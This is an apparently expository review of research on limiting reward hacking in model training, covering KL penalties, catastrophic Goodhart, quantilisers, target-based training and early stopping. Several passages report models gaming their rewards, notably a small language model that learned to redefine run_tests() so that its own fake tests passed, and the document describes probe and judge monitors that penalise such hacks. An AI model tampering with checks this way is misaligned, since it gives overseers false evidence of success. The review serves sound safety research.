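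Real training departs from this baseline because it takes small steps on a network that uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues measured this difference with a tiny transformer that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 prompts, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many prompts shared a wrong answer, and trained on the pass rate alone. Before training, 12.8 per cent of accepted answers were hacks. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, the share fell to 2.5 per cent, because training penalised that answer on every other prompt. When one wrong answer worked on every prompt, the share averaged 16 per cent, but the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, so the rise could be due to chance.

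Tripling the learning rate that Li and colleagues used for their main results raised the hack share for the universal wrong answer by 60 percentage points, and the share rose in all ten runs. Both learning rates brought the pass rate to within a thousandth of the best, so the higher rate added almost no proxy reward. Choosing the smallest learning rate that comes this close to the best pass rate would therefore have limited optimisation here with very little loss of proxy reward.

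### What the penalty did in experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, β, in reinforcement learning with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than the run without one but no measurable advantage in gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The penalty also made the gold score settle earlier, at a smaller KL divergence, so a penalised run ended up where an unpenalised run would have been if stopped sooner.

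The penalty can still be useful when an unpenalised run would go past its peak, because a suitable β can hold the policy near the peak without anyone having to choose when to stop. But the penalty did not raise the peak, and finding a suitable β requires the same outside measure of quality as finding the right stopping point. Gao and colleagues add that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

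Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also has a built-in limit on how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

The penalty looks better in experiments that compare final results instead of results at equal KL distance. Coste and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty prevented overoptimisation of a single reward model but lowered performance. Laidlaw and colleagues optimised a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger one to measure the true reward, which fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty but rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty they tried. Neither result contradicts Gao's, because stopping early might have done as well.

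A KL penalty can also reduce the damage from training without making training worthwhile. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to navigate to a target viewpoint. The starting model, which had learned from examples, succeeded in 24.8 per cent of attempts. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 15.0 per cent with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, and to 9.4 per cent with a weaker penalty of β = 0.01. The lower success rates do not prove reward hacking, because training can fail for other reasons.

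*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), proposes penalising steepness in the reward instead of distance. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change to the answer loses most of the score. Their method penalises the squared gradient of the expected reward, which measures how steeply that reward changes with the model's parameters, and so favours flat optima. In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on school mathematics while a larger model judged its answers. Without the penalty, the gradient grew suddenly just as the true reward collapsed, and the collapse did not happen when the penalty was applied.

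The method did better than a KL penalty on summarisation and on mathematics, whether rules or a language model scored the answers. Ackermann and colleagues also got better results from a KL penalty when they reset its reference policy during training, which lets the policy move much further from its starting point. This is evidence against total distance being the cause of hacking. However, their theory covers only sharp errors, and a scorer that consistently overrates a whole style of answer would produce a flat optimum that is still wrong.

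### Why many reasoning models train without it

Developers of reasoning models have often removed the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the reasoning model R1, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 among the recipes without a KL penalty. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as other recipes that dropped it.

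Developers who drop the penalty usually do so because it hinders learning. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0 on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference was almost zero, and the policy's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, stopped improving much. The developers then used β = 0 throughout. In the Open-Reasoner-Zero experiments, the penalty limited how much longer answers became during training, and reasoning models tend to need that growth.

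Other comparisons found smaller or mixed effects:

| Study | Effect of removing the KL penalty |
|---|---|
| *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) | Average score on two mathematics competitions and a set of science questions rose by 2.4 points for one model and 1.9 for another |
| *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) | Average accuracy changed by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.8 points under three training methods |
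| *APO* (2025) | A model that reads images learned mathematical reasoning faster, but did worse on general benchmarks |

These studies all measure benchmark accuracy, and none reports an exploit rate. When the check compares a final answer with a known solution, there may be little to exploit, so the penalty has a downside and little reward hacking to prevent. The results are much weaker evidence about coding agents that can edit their own tests, or about training on a language model's verdicts. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty when training on such verdicts risks reward hacking. The result in *APO* also suggests that the penalty helps a model keep abilities that the training tasks don't exercise.

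Some training runs with a nominal KL penalty may in effect have had none. A common way to estimate KL divergence is to average ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) over outputs sampled from the current policy. This estimates the divergence correctly, but differentiating the sampled expression gives the wrong gradient for training. The reference term is constant, so it drops out, leaving only the gradient of ln π(y), which averages to zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. The correct gradient multiplies the gradient of ln π(y) by ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) before averaging.

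*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested the faulty version on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Some runs became unstable, and the stable runs on the Qwen model performed much like training with no penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also found that this version does not restrain the policy. With correct estimates, a larger β reached the same training reward at a smaller KL divergence. This agrees with Gao's result for the proxy reward but does not show how β affects the true reward. Skywork used a different estimator, and its penalty clearly affected the policy. An ablation that finds no effect from β should therefore report the measured KL divergence, to show that the penalty was working.

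### Large errors at almost no distance

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a small KL divergence guarantees that reward errors stay small. They write the proxy reward as true reward plus error, and the answer depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

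If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof constructs them by slightly raising the probability of very high-scoring outputs. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that does so once in a hundred outputs gains at least about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least about 10 points on average, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

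Suppose the original probability of scoring above t is P. Raising it to c/t adds at least about c to the average score and produces a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P). With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, P = e^(−t), the KL divergence needed to gain 10 points stays at about 10 nats however large t is.

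This barely improves the true reward. Nearly all of the policy's outputs are the same as before, and if the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can't change its average by much. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow during ordinary training with a fixed β. They are more worried about a cap on KL divergence, because a policy at the cap could make room for more extreme exploits by giving up quality in its other answers.

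If the tails are light instead, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in proxy reward, and that gain approaches zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of true reward, so a stronger penalty only reduces the true reward it achieves.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

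They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points on average. These reward models therefore don't seem to allow the exploits the theorem describes, which gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

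The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is harder to defend. Gao's gold scores fell under strong optimisation, which light-tailed independent errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do harm. Suppose true quality follows a standard bell curve, and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad answers, but its errors on middling answers have twice the spread of quality itself. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with large errors in their favour, so stricter selection never gets much beyond middling quality.

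Bounded rewards, which include any pass/fail check, rule out the catastrophic case, but they are not always suitable. For example, a trading agent whose rewards have a floor would have no reason to avoid enormous losses. Bounded rewards can still be hacked in ordinary ways, as the three-answer example shows.

### Close to a prediction of trusted behaviour

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, which would apply even if the reward had no extreme errors. The reference policy in RLHF is a language model that only approximates the people whose behaviour developers trust, so a policy can stay close to the model without behaving like those people.

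Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but a model of that person gives the action a probability of 0.5 per cent because it has too little data to rule it out. The model is excellent by the usual measure of prediction error, at only 0.005 nats from the person. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

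Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst in new situations. Their reference policy is an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the person's past behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each such program, another behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then starts to maximise reward, so past data fits both equally well. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first's weight, and a policy that switches to its behaviour adds at most about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the reference over its whole lifetime. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

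Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, both as the reference policy and to play a student in a conversation. The trained policy played the teacher. Its reward was a separate sentiment model's score for how positive the student's replies were, which is a poor measure of teaching. They first tried a fixed penalty, but could not find a workable coefficient. Either the penalty failed to restrain the policy once it found a rewarding strategy, or it stopped the policy from learning anything. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

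With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. Once the conversation consisted of blank messages, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the policy partly learned the same behaviour. The tighter budget reduced the harm, but the result was still worse than no training. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the reference policy to the 10-nat policy in 85 per cent of pairs, and the 10-nat policy to the 20-nat policy in 82 per cent.

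The same total budget allows fewer nats per token in longer conversations. Yet with 10 nats, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 it was more frequent. A per-token limit can therefore look strict and still let a policy change the whole course of a conversation. The experiment only partly supports the theory, since Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and the simplicity of silence does not come from maximising reward. It also used few runs, three with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because it had learned too little.

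They propose a more cautious reference policy. It would take each action with the lowest probability given by any plausible model of the trusted person, and with the remaining probability it would ask a human for help. An action with zero probability under any plausible model is therefore ruled out. If the set of plausible models includes the true one, a KL limit measured from this policy is at least as strict as one measured from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy at scale, so the proposal is untested.

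### Penalising where the policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking by comparison with a reference policy and also penalise distance from that policy, but their penalty compares the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. This comparison picks up gradual drift, like that of the insulin pump, which a comparison of single choices misses.

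They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which is the ratio of the new policy's visiting frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It penalises rare events that become common much more heavily. If an exploit goes from one visit in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats but the χ² divergence is 100.

With this measure they can prove a lower bound on the true reward:

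true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and each gain is measured relative to that policy, in standard deviations of its own reward. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.5 standard deviations. The paper also shows that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give this kind of guarantee.

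They tested the penalties in five environments. Three were the traffic simulator, the insulin pump and the chatbot. The fourth was a simulated epidemic, in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid, but it can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better throughout.

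| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

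The ordinary KL penalty avoided the collapse in every environment, but for the epidemic and the insulin pump it left the policy only about as good as the reference. The new penalty allowed real improvement in both. With the insulin pump, it achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have, but in the epidemic only a small part. The chatbot gives a single answer to each prompt, so comparing states and actions is the same as comparing answers, and the two penalties differ only in whether they use χ² or KL.

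Comparing visited states gave a more consistent advantage than using χ² instead of KL. In the epidemic environment, a KL penalty on visited states produced the best median, −10.24. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their theorem applies to KL divergence between the frequencies with which states are visited, so a KL penalty on visited states doesn't remove the problem of heavy tails.

Each figure in the table comes from the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not identify without access to the true reward. The recommended value in theory is the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − r²), but estimating r requires some measurement of the true reward. The χ² penalty on visits worked over a wider range of coefficients, so a rough guess is less risky. However, it is harder to compute, because visiting frequencies have no simple formula. Laidlaw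 and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and use its output to estimate the ratio of their visiting frequencies, so the penalty's accuracy depends on the network's.

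## Do agents that aim for good enough hack less?

A KL penalty restrains an agent that would otherwise maximise its proxy reward. Mild optimisation instead changes the agent's aim from the highest score to a good enough one. The simplest version is satisficing, in which any score at or above a target counts as success.

A satisficer can still hack, because an exploit can also meet its target. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the good answer had a proxy reward of 1 and the exploit had 2, so either answer meets a target of 1. If the satisficer samples from the reference policy until an answer reaches the target, it will give the good answer 999 times in 1,000, because the good answer is that much more common. If it searches for the highest-scoring answer instead, it will give the exploit every time. In Countdown-Code, tampering with the check earns the same score as solving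 the problem, so no target can exclude tampering without also excluding real solutions.

A target can still remove a reason to cheat if honest work is enough to reach it. A commenter on Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If the bonus stops growing at a pass mark, good teachers who care about teaching can earn it without teaching to the test, while bad teachers still gain by teaching to it. A reply to the comment points out that all the teachers might exploit the measure as far as they can.

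### The quantiliser and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful rule in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and draws from that fraction with the same relative odds as in the original distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody has inspected any of them.

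The guarantee takes two steps to prove:

1. The actions in the top fraction had probabilities that added up to q. They must now add up to 1, so the quantiliser divides each by q. It never takes any other action, apart from one on the boundary that may keep part of its share. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
2. Give every action a harm of zero or more. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of probability times harm. No term in the sum grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so neither does the total.

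If people acting normally cause some disaster once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes it at most 1% of the time, which is 100 times as often. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster is or which actions lead to it.

The exploit in the three-answer example also has a baseline probability of 1 in 10,000, and it reaches the bound exactly because it has the highest proxy reward.

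| q | Mediocre | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (reference policy) | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A quantiliser with any q between 0.1 and 10 per cent gets a true reward of at least 90 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the best KL penalty. At q = 10%, the quantiliser is 2.3 nats from the reference policy. A KL-penalised policy at the same distance would use the exploit about 10 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often as the quantiliser, because KL divergence limits only the average change and not the change for each output, as a quantiliser does.

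Taylor also proved that no other rule earns more proxy reward under the same guarantee. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee, because all the harm might lie in that action. Every rule that meets the guarantee must therefore stay within this cap, and the rule that earns the most proxy reward gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, moving down the ranking until no probability is left.

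### Drawing from the top and drawing the very top

Best-of-n has a similar cap. An exploit can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of getting it in a single draw. Best-of-100 and a 1 per cent quantiliser therefore have the same worst case, though the quantiliser's average pick ranks slightly higher, at the 99.5th percentile instead of the 99th.

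Best-of-n and quantilisation differ more when both use the same number of samples. Suppose a designer draws 1,000 answers, and the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 of all possible answers are exploits. Keeping the single best answer selects an exploit 9.5 per cent of the time. Picking at random from the best ten, which approximates a 1 per cent quantiliser, selects one about 1 per cent of the time. Best-of-n favours the highest-scoring answers, where the proxy is most likely to be wrong, while the quantiliser is equally likely to pick any answer in its top fraction.

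### What the guarantee needs

The bound is only useful if harm is rare under the trusted distribution. If actions drawn from that distribution cause harm 2 per cent of the time, the bound at q = 1% is 200 per cent, which rules out nothing. The distribution also has to be accurate, and Cohen and colleagues' objection to KL penalties applies here too. If a model of a trusted person gives a 0.5 per cent probability to something the person would never do, a 1 per cent quantiliser built on that model could do it half the time.

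Less obviously, the proxy must not leave out large benefits. Trusted actions may sometimes do great good that the proxy misses, and that good may offset their hidden harms. A quantiliser can multiply the harms by 1/q while losing the benefits. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when this matters by writing the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part whose average under the trusted distribution is at least −k.

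If the hidden part is never positive, the quantiliser's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. Suppose k is 0.1 and the average proxy reward is 10 for the whole trusted distribution, 14 for its top tenth and 16 for its top hundredth. Imitation guarantees 9.9, a 10 per cent quantiliser guarantees 13, and a 1 per cent quantiliser guarantees only 6. If the hidden part can be hugely positive but its losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full maximisation, depending on the numbers. If neither its gains nor its losses are limited, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

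In his post, Carey argues that the last case is the realistic one for a fully autonomous system, whose actions could have enormous effects either way. Quantilisers would suit narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a human is enough and the reward and demonstrations together cover everything important.

The guarantee also depends on how the designer counts the options. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider a case where many routes lead to one exploit. A quantiliser that draws from the top-scoring routes will mostly pick routes to that exploit. They therefore have the quantiliser choose among sources of reward, and prove a bound for that version. However, they say the general algorithm needs too much data and computation for practical use.

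### Repeated choices and lost performance

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. This is because the caps multiply, so an agent that makes ten choices, each with q = 50%, can make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the baseline. If each bad action does separate harm, the total harm is still at most twice the baseline. But some harms come from combinations of actions, as when many ordinary trades together crash a market, and for those the bound is 1,024 times the baseline.

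One reply is to quantilise whole plans instead of single actions. Drawing one plan from the top 1 per cent of plans restores the cap of 100, however long the plan is, but greatly reduces performance. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps whose scores follow a bell curve. Drawing every step from its own top 1 per cent raises the score by about 2.7 standard deviations per step. Drawing the whole plan from the top 1 per cent of plans raises it by only 0.27 per step, a tenth as much.

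Even for a single choice, the trusted distribution limits what the agent can achieve. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses quantilising the outputs of a language model that imitates a good person. With one sample, the system is as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry as it is to take over the world, and both are very unlikely. Prompting the model to imitate an unusually capable person lets the system achieve more, but it also replaces the distribution that people had reason to trust.

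The agent might also not stay mild. A satisficer could decide to build a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to reach a target. MIRI replies that a quantiliser would rarely do this if handing control to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. If people would do it once in a million choices, a 1 per cent quantiliser would do it at most once in 10,000. That limit is less reassuring when the agent makes many thousands of choices. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its own algorithm when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

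### Tests of quantilisers

There is little experimental evidence compared with the amount of theory. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a contributor to Forethought's newsletter said how to train one was an open problem. The direct tests described below used a grid of 25 squares and three simple games.

Everitt and colleagues placed one, two or four goal squares on the grid, each with a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Empty squares gave 0.1. Their quantiliser explored the grid, chose at random among the squares whose displayed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there, so it is closer to a satisficer that picks at random than to Taylor's design. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns to maximise reward, and with a softmax version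 that acts more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | 1 goal square | 2 goal squares | 4 goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

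With four goal squares, an even choice among five squares should give 0.9 × 4/5, or 0.72, which is close to the measured average. About one run in five should still end on the corrupt square and stay there, which fits the large spread between runs. The rule made hacking less common across runs, but did nothing to reduce it in the runs that ended on that square. The results with one goal square are harder to explain. All three thresholds admit the same two squares, so each should have given about 0.45. Something other than the stated rule must have lowered the scores.

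Carey's three games had more realistic faults in their rewards. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and a maximiser sat on the right-hand hill instead of crossing the finish line. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a forward lean, and a maximiser leaned over and fell instead of walking. In Video Pinball, a maximiser scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalised. To build the quantilisers, Carey collected 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. He ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction, q, which ranged from 50 down to 1 per cent.

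The quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three games. But only the 1 per cent quantiliser in Hopper clearly beat a network that imitated all the recordings and so did not optimise the proxy at all. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than this network, even though Video Pinball was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 per cent of the pinball recordings is about four games.

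### Training towards a target

A related approach trains a language model to bring its expected score to a chosen level instead of raising it as high as possible. Such designs are often called aspiration-based. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested several versions on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to write the next line of everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how closely the line's wording matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true reward was an average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety.

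They first trained on each proxy alone, without a KL penalty, and found that the true reward rose and then fell. From these runs they estimated the pair of proxy scores at which the true reward peaked, 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent. These scores differed from the peaks for each proxy alone because the proxies are correlated.

Their most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring both proxy scores to hit their targets. Each proxy has a weight that training adjusts. The weight rises while the score is below its target and falls while the score is above it. If the weight drops below zero, training pushes the score back down. Many policies can hit the targets, and plain satisficing doesn't specify which to choose, whereas this version favours the one closest to the reference policy.

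This version and one that treated the targets as minimums both earned more true reward than ordinary training with a KL penalty, over five runs of each. The version with minimums overshot the intent target and ended with slightly less true reward than the first. Two other versions did less well. One penalised distance from the targets, with fixed weights. The other maximised both proxies but did not let them exceed the targets. Its weights sometimes swung back and forth during training, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute its weaker results to this instability.

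The targets had to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10 per cent too low, the true reward rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they set them 10 per cent too high, the policy overoptimised. They also found workable targets within a single, longer training run by adjusting them whenever they measured the true reward. All these methods need some access to the true reward, as does choosing a stopping point or a KL coefficient. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the approach to a single learned reward model. It finds the target in the same way, by training without a KL penalty and comparing the scores with those of a gold model.

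### Capping and flattening rewards

A target for the average score still allows individual outputs to score far above it. With a single proxy, the policy that meets that target while staying closest to the reference is one of the KL-penalised policies from the previous section, with β set to match the target. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.91 corresponds to β = 0.25, and the model then uses the exploit 4.5 per cent of the time.

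Capping the reward of each output at 1 gives the exploit and the good answer the same score, as under a pass/fail check, so the ratio of exploits to good answers stays at 1 to 999 at any β. As the penalty weakens, the true reward approaches 99.9 per cent. But a cap of 2 or more would change nothing here, and one set too low would give good answers and better ones the same reward. A cap also can't help if the reference policy already produces the exploit as often as the good answer.

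*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes a method that needs no fixed cap. At each step of the text, the method checks the model's most likely next word or word fragment. If that choice is expected to earn far more reward than a typical one, training makes it less likely. The reasoning resembles that of Ackermann and colleagues, who expect exploits to be sharp peaks in the reward.

The experiment compared 50 small models trained with this method and 50 trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward for positive sentiment normally peaked at about 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" scored 1. The word appeared in 85 per cent of the ordinary models' outputs and 26 per cent of the others'. Without the bonus, the two groups' scores were indistinguishable, though training with the new method took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long.

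The models trained with the new method also stayed much closer to the reference policy, so they may simply have been learning more slowly. Their average reward stayed below 0.5 for most of training but rose above it near the end, which is possible only with the bonus word. A longer run might therefore have produced much more hacking.

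## Does shorter training prevent exploitation or only postpone it?

Stopping a training run sooner is the simplest way to optimise less. Its effect on reward hacking depends on whether the policy has discovered an exploit that works. Before it has, there is nothing for training to amplify. After discovery, training rewards the exploit and so makes it more common. Stopping partway through this amplification leaves a policy that already hacks some of the time.

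### Finding an exploit and making it common

If each answer contains the exploit with probability p, the chance that at least one of n answers contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Answers sampled (n) | Exploit in 1 of 10,000 answers | Exploit in 1 of 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.002% |
| 256 | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 51,200 | 99.4% | 5% |

The last row represents a run of 200 steps with 256 answers per step. Halving the length of that run would lower the chance of finding the more common exploit only to 92 per cent, but it would halve the chance of finding the rarer one. Shorter training can therefore prevent discovery only when the exploit is rare compared with the number of answers sampled.

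How strongly training amplifies an exploit depends on what else earns reward. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, in units of standard deviation. If rewards are either high or low, a high reward is nearly four standard deviations above the average when only one answer in 16 earns it, but only one above when eight do. Training therefore reinforces a lone exploit on a problem the model can't solve much more strongly than an exploit that appears alongside many correct answers.

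This kind of growth can look sudden. Suppose, as an invented example, that an exploit starts in 1 of 10,000 answers and training doubles its odds every ten steps. The exploit would appear in fewer than 1 per cent of answers after 60 steps, 9 per cent after 100 and half after about 133. Someone who stopped at step 60 would see almost no hacking and might conclude that the limit on training had prevented it.

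### One loophole on every problem

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), a study posted on LessWrong, trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt described a function called run_tests() that would evaluate the solution, but left out that a solution could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and using the right format earned 0.5 more. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

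Each run lasted 200 steps, and each step used 256 answers, 16 to each of 16 problems. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in only 0.09 per cent of answers. At that rate, it should make an attempt every four or five steps, with a 90 per cent chance of at least one in the first ten. Yet it took about 80 to 100 steps to start hacking regularly. The study calls this the discovery of the loophole, but at the initial rate the model would already have made about 20 attempts by then. Some of those attempts would have failed the model's own tests and received no extra reward, so the delay probably included both the time to find a working exploit and the time for training to amplify it.

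In every run without an intervention, the model ended up hacking. The trained models hacked in about 79 per cent of test answers, even though the test prompts gave the evaluation function different names. In another 14 per cent, they solved the problem but still replaced the tests. In some runs, outright hacks later took the place of some of these correct answers, so the models were unlearning how to solve some problems.

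The model also learned to hack within 200 steps under different prompts and with two other loopholes, though the study tried each variation only once. When the prompt explained that the tests raise an error if a case fails, the final exploit rate was about 21 per cent.

### The same number of steps without hacking

The study then repeated the training with penalties for hacking. When exact labels identified every hack and a penalty cancelled the 3 points it earned, hacking stayed near zero for all 200 steps. These models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Training length did not by itself determine how much the models hacked, since the same number of steps led to heavy hacking under one reward and almost none under another. The penalty improves the proxy reward rather than limiting optimisation.

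Removing the labelled hacks from the training updates, without penalising them, left an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent. The updates still included answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and such attempts kept increasing.

When a tenth of the labels were flipped at random, one of three penalised runs still learned to hack, because hacking earned more on average than an honest answer on problems the model couldn't solve. A hack earned 3.5 points the tenth of the time it escaped the penalty and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8, while an honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the average for a hack to −0.1, but it would also penalise correct answers more heavily when their labels were wrong.

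The penalty worked better when it was based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe was only about 80 per cent accurate during training, but none of the three penalised runs learned to hack. The probe's training examples came from models that had already learned to hack in this setting, and developers often lack such examples.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the runs to 400 steps and repeated each setup with ten random seeds. Most runs now learned to hack despite a penalty from a probe trained on other kinds of data or from a language model judge. A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment was again highly effective. The near-zero results therefore depend on having a good idea of what the hack looks like.

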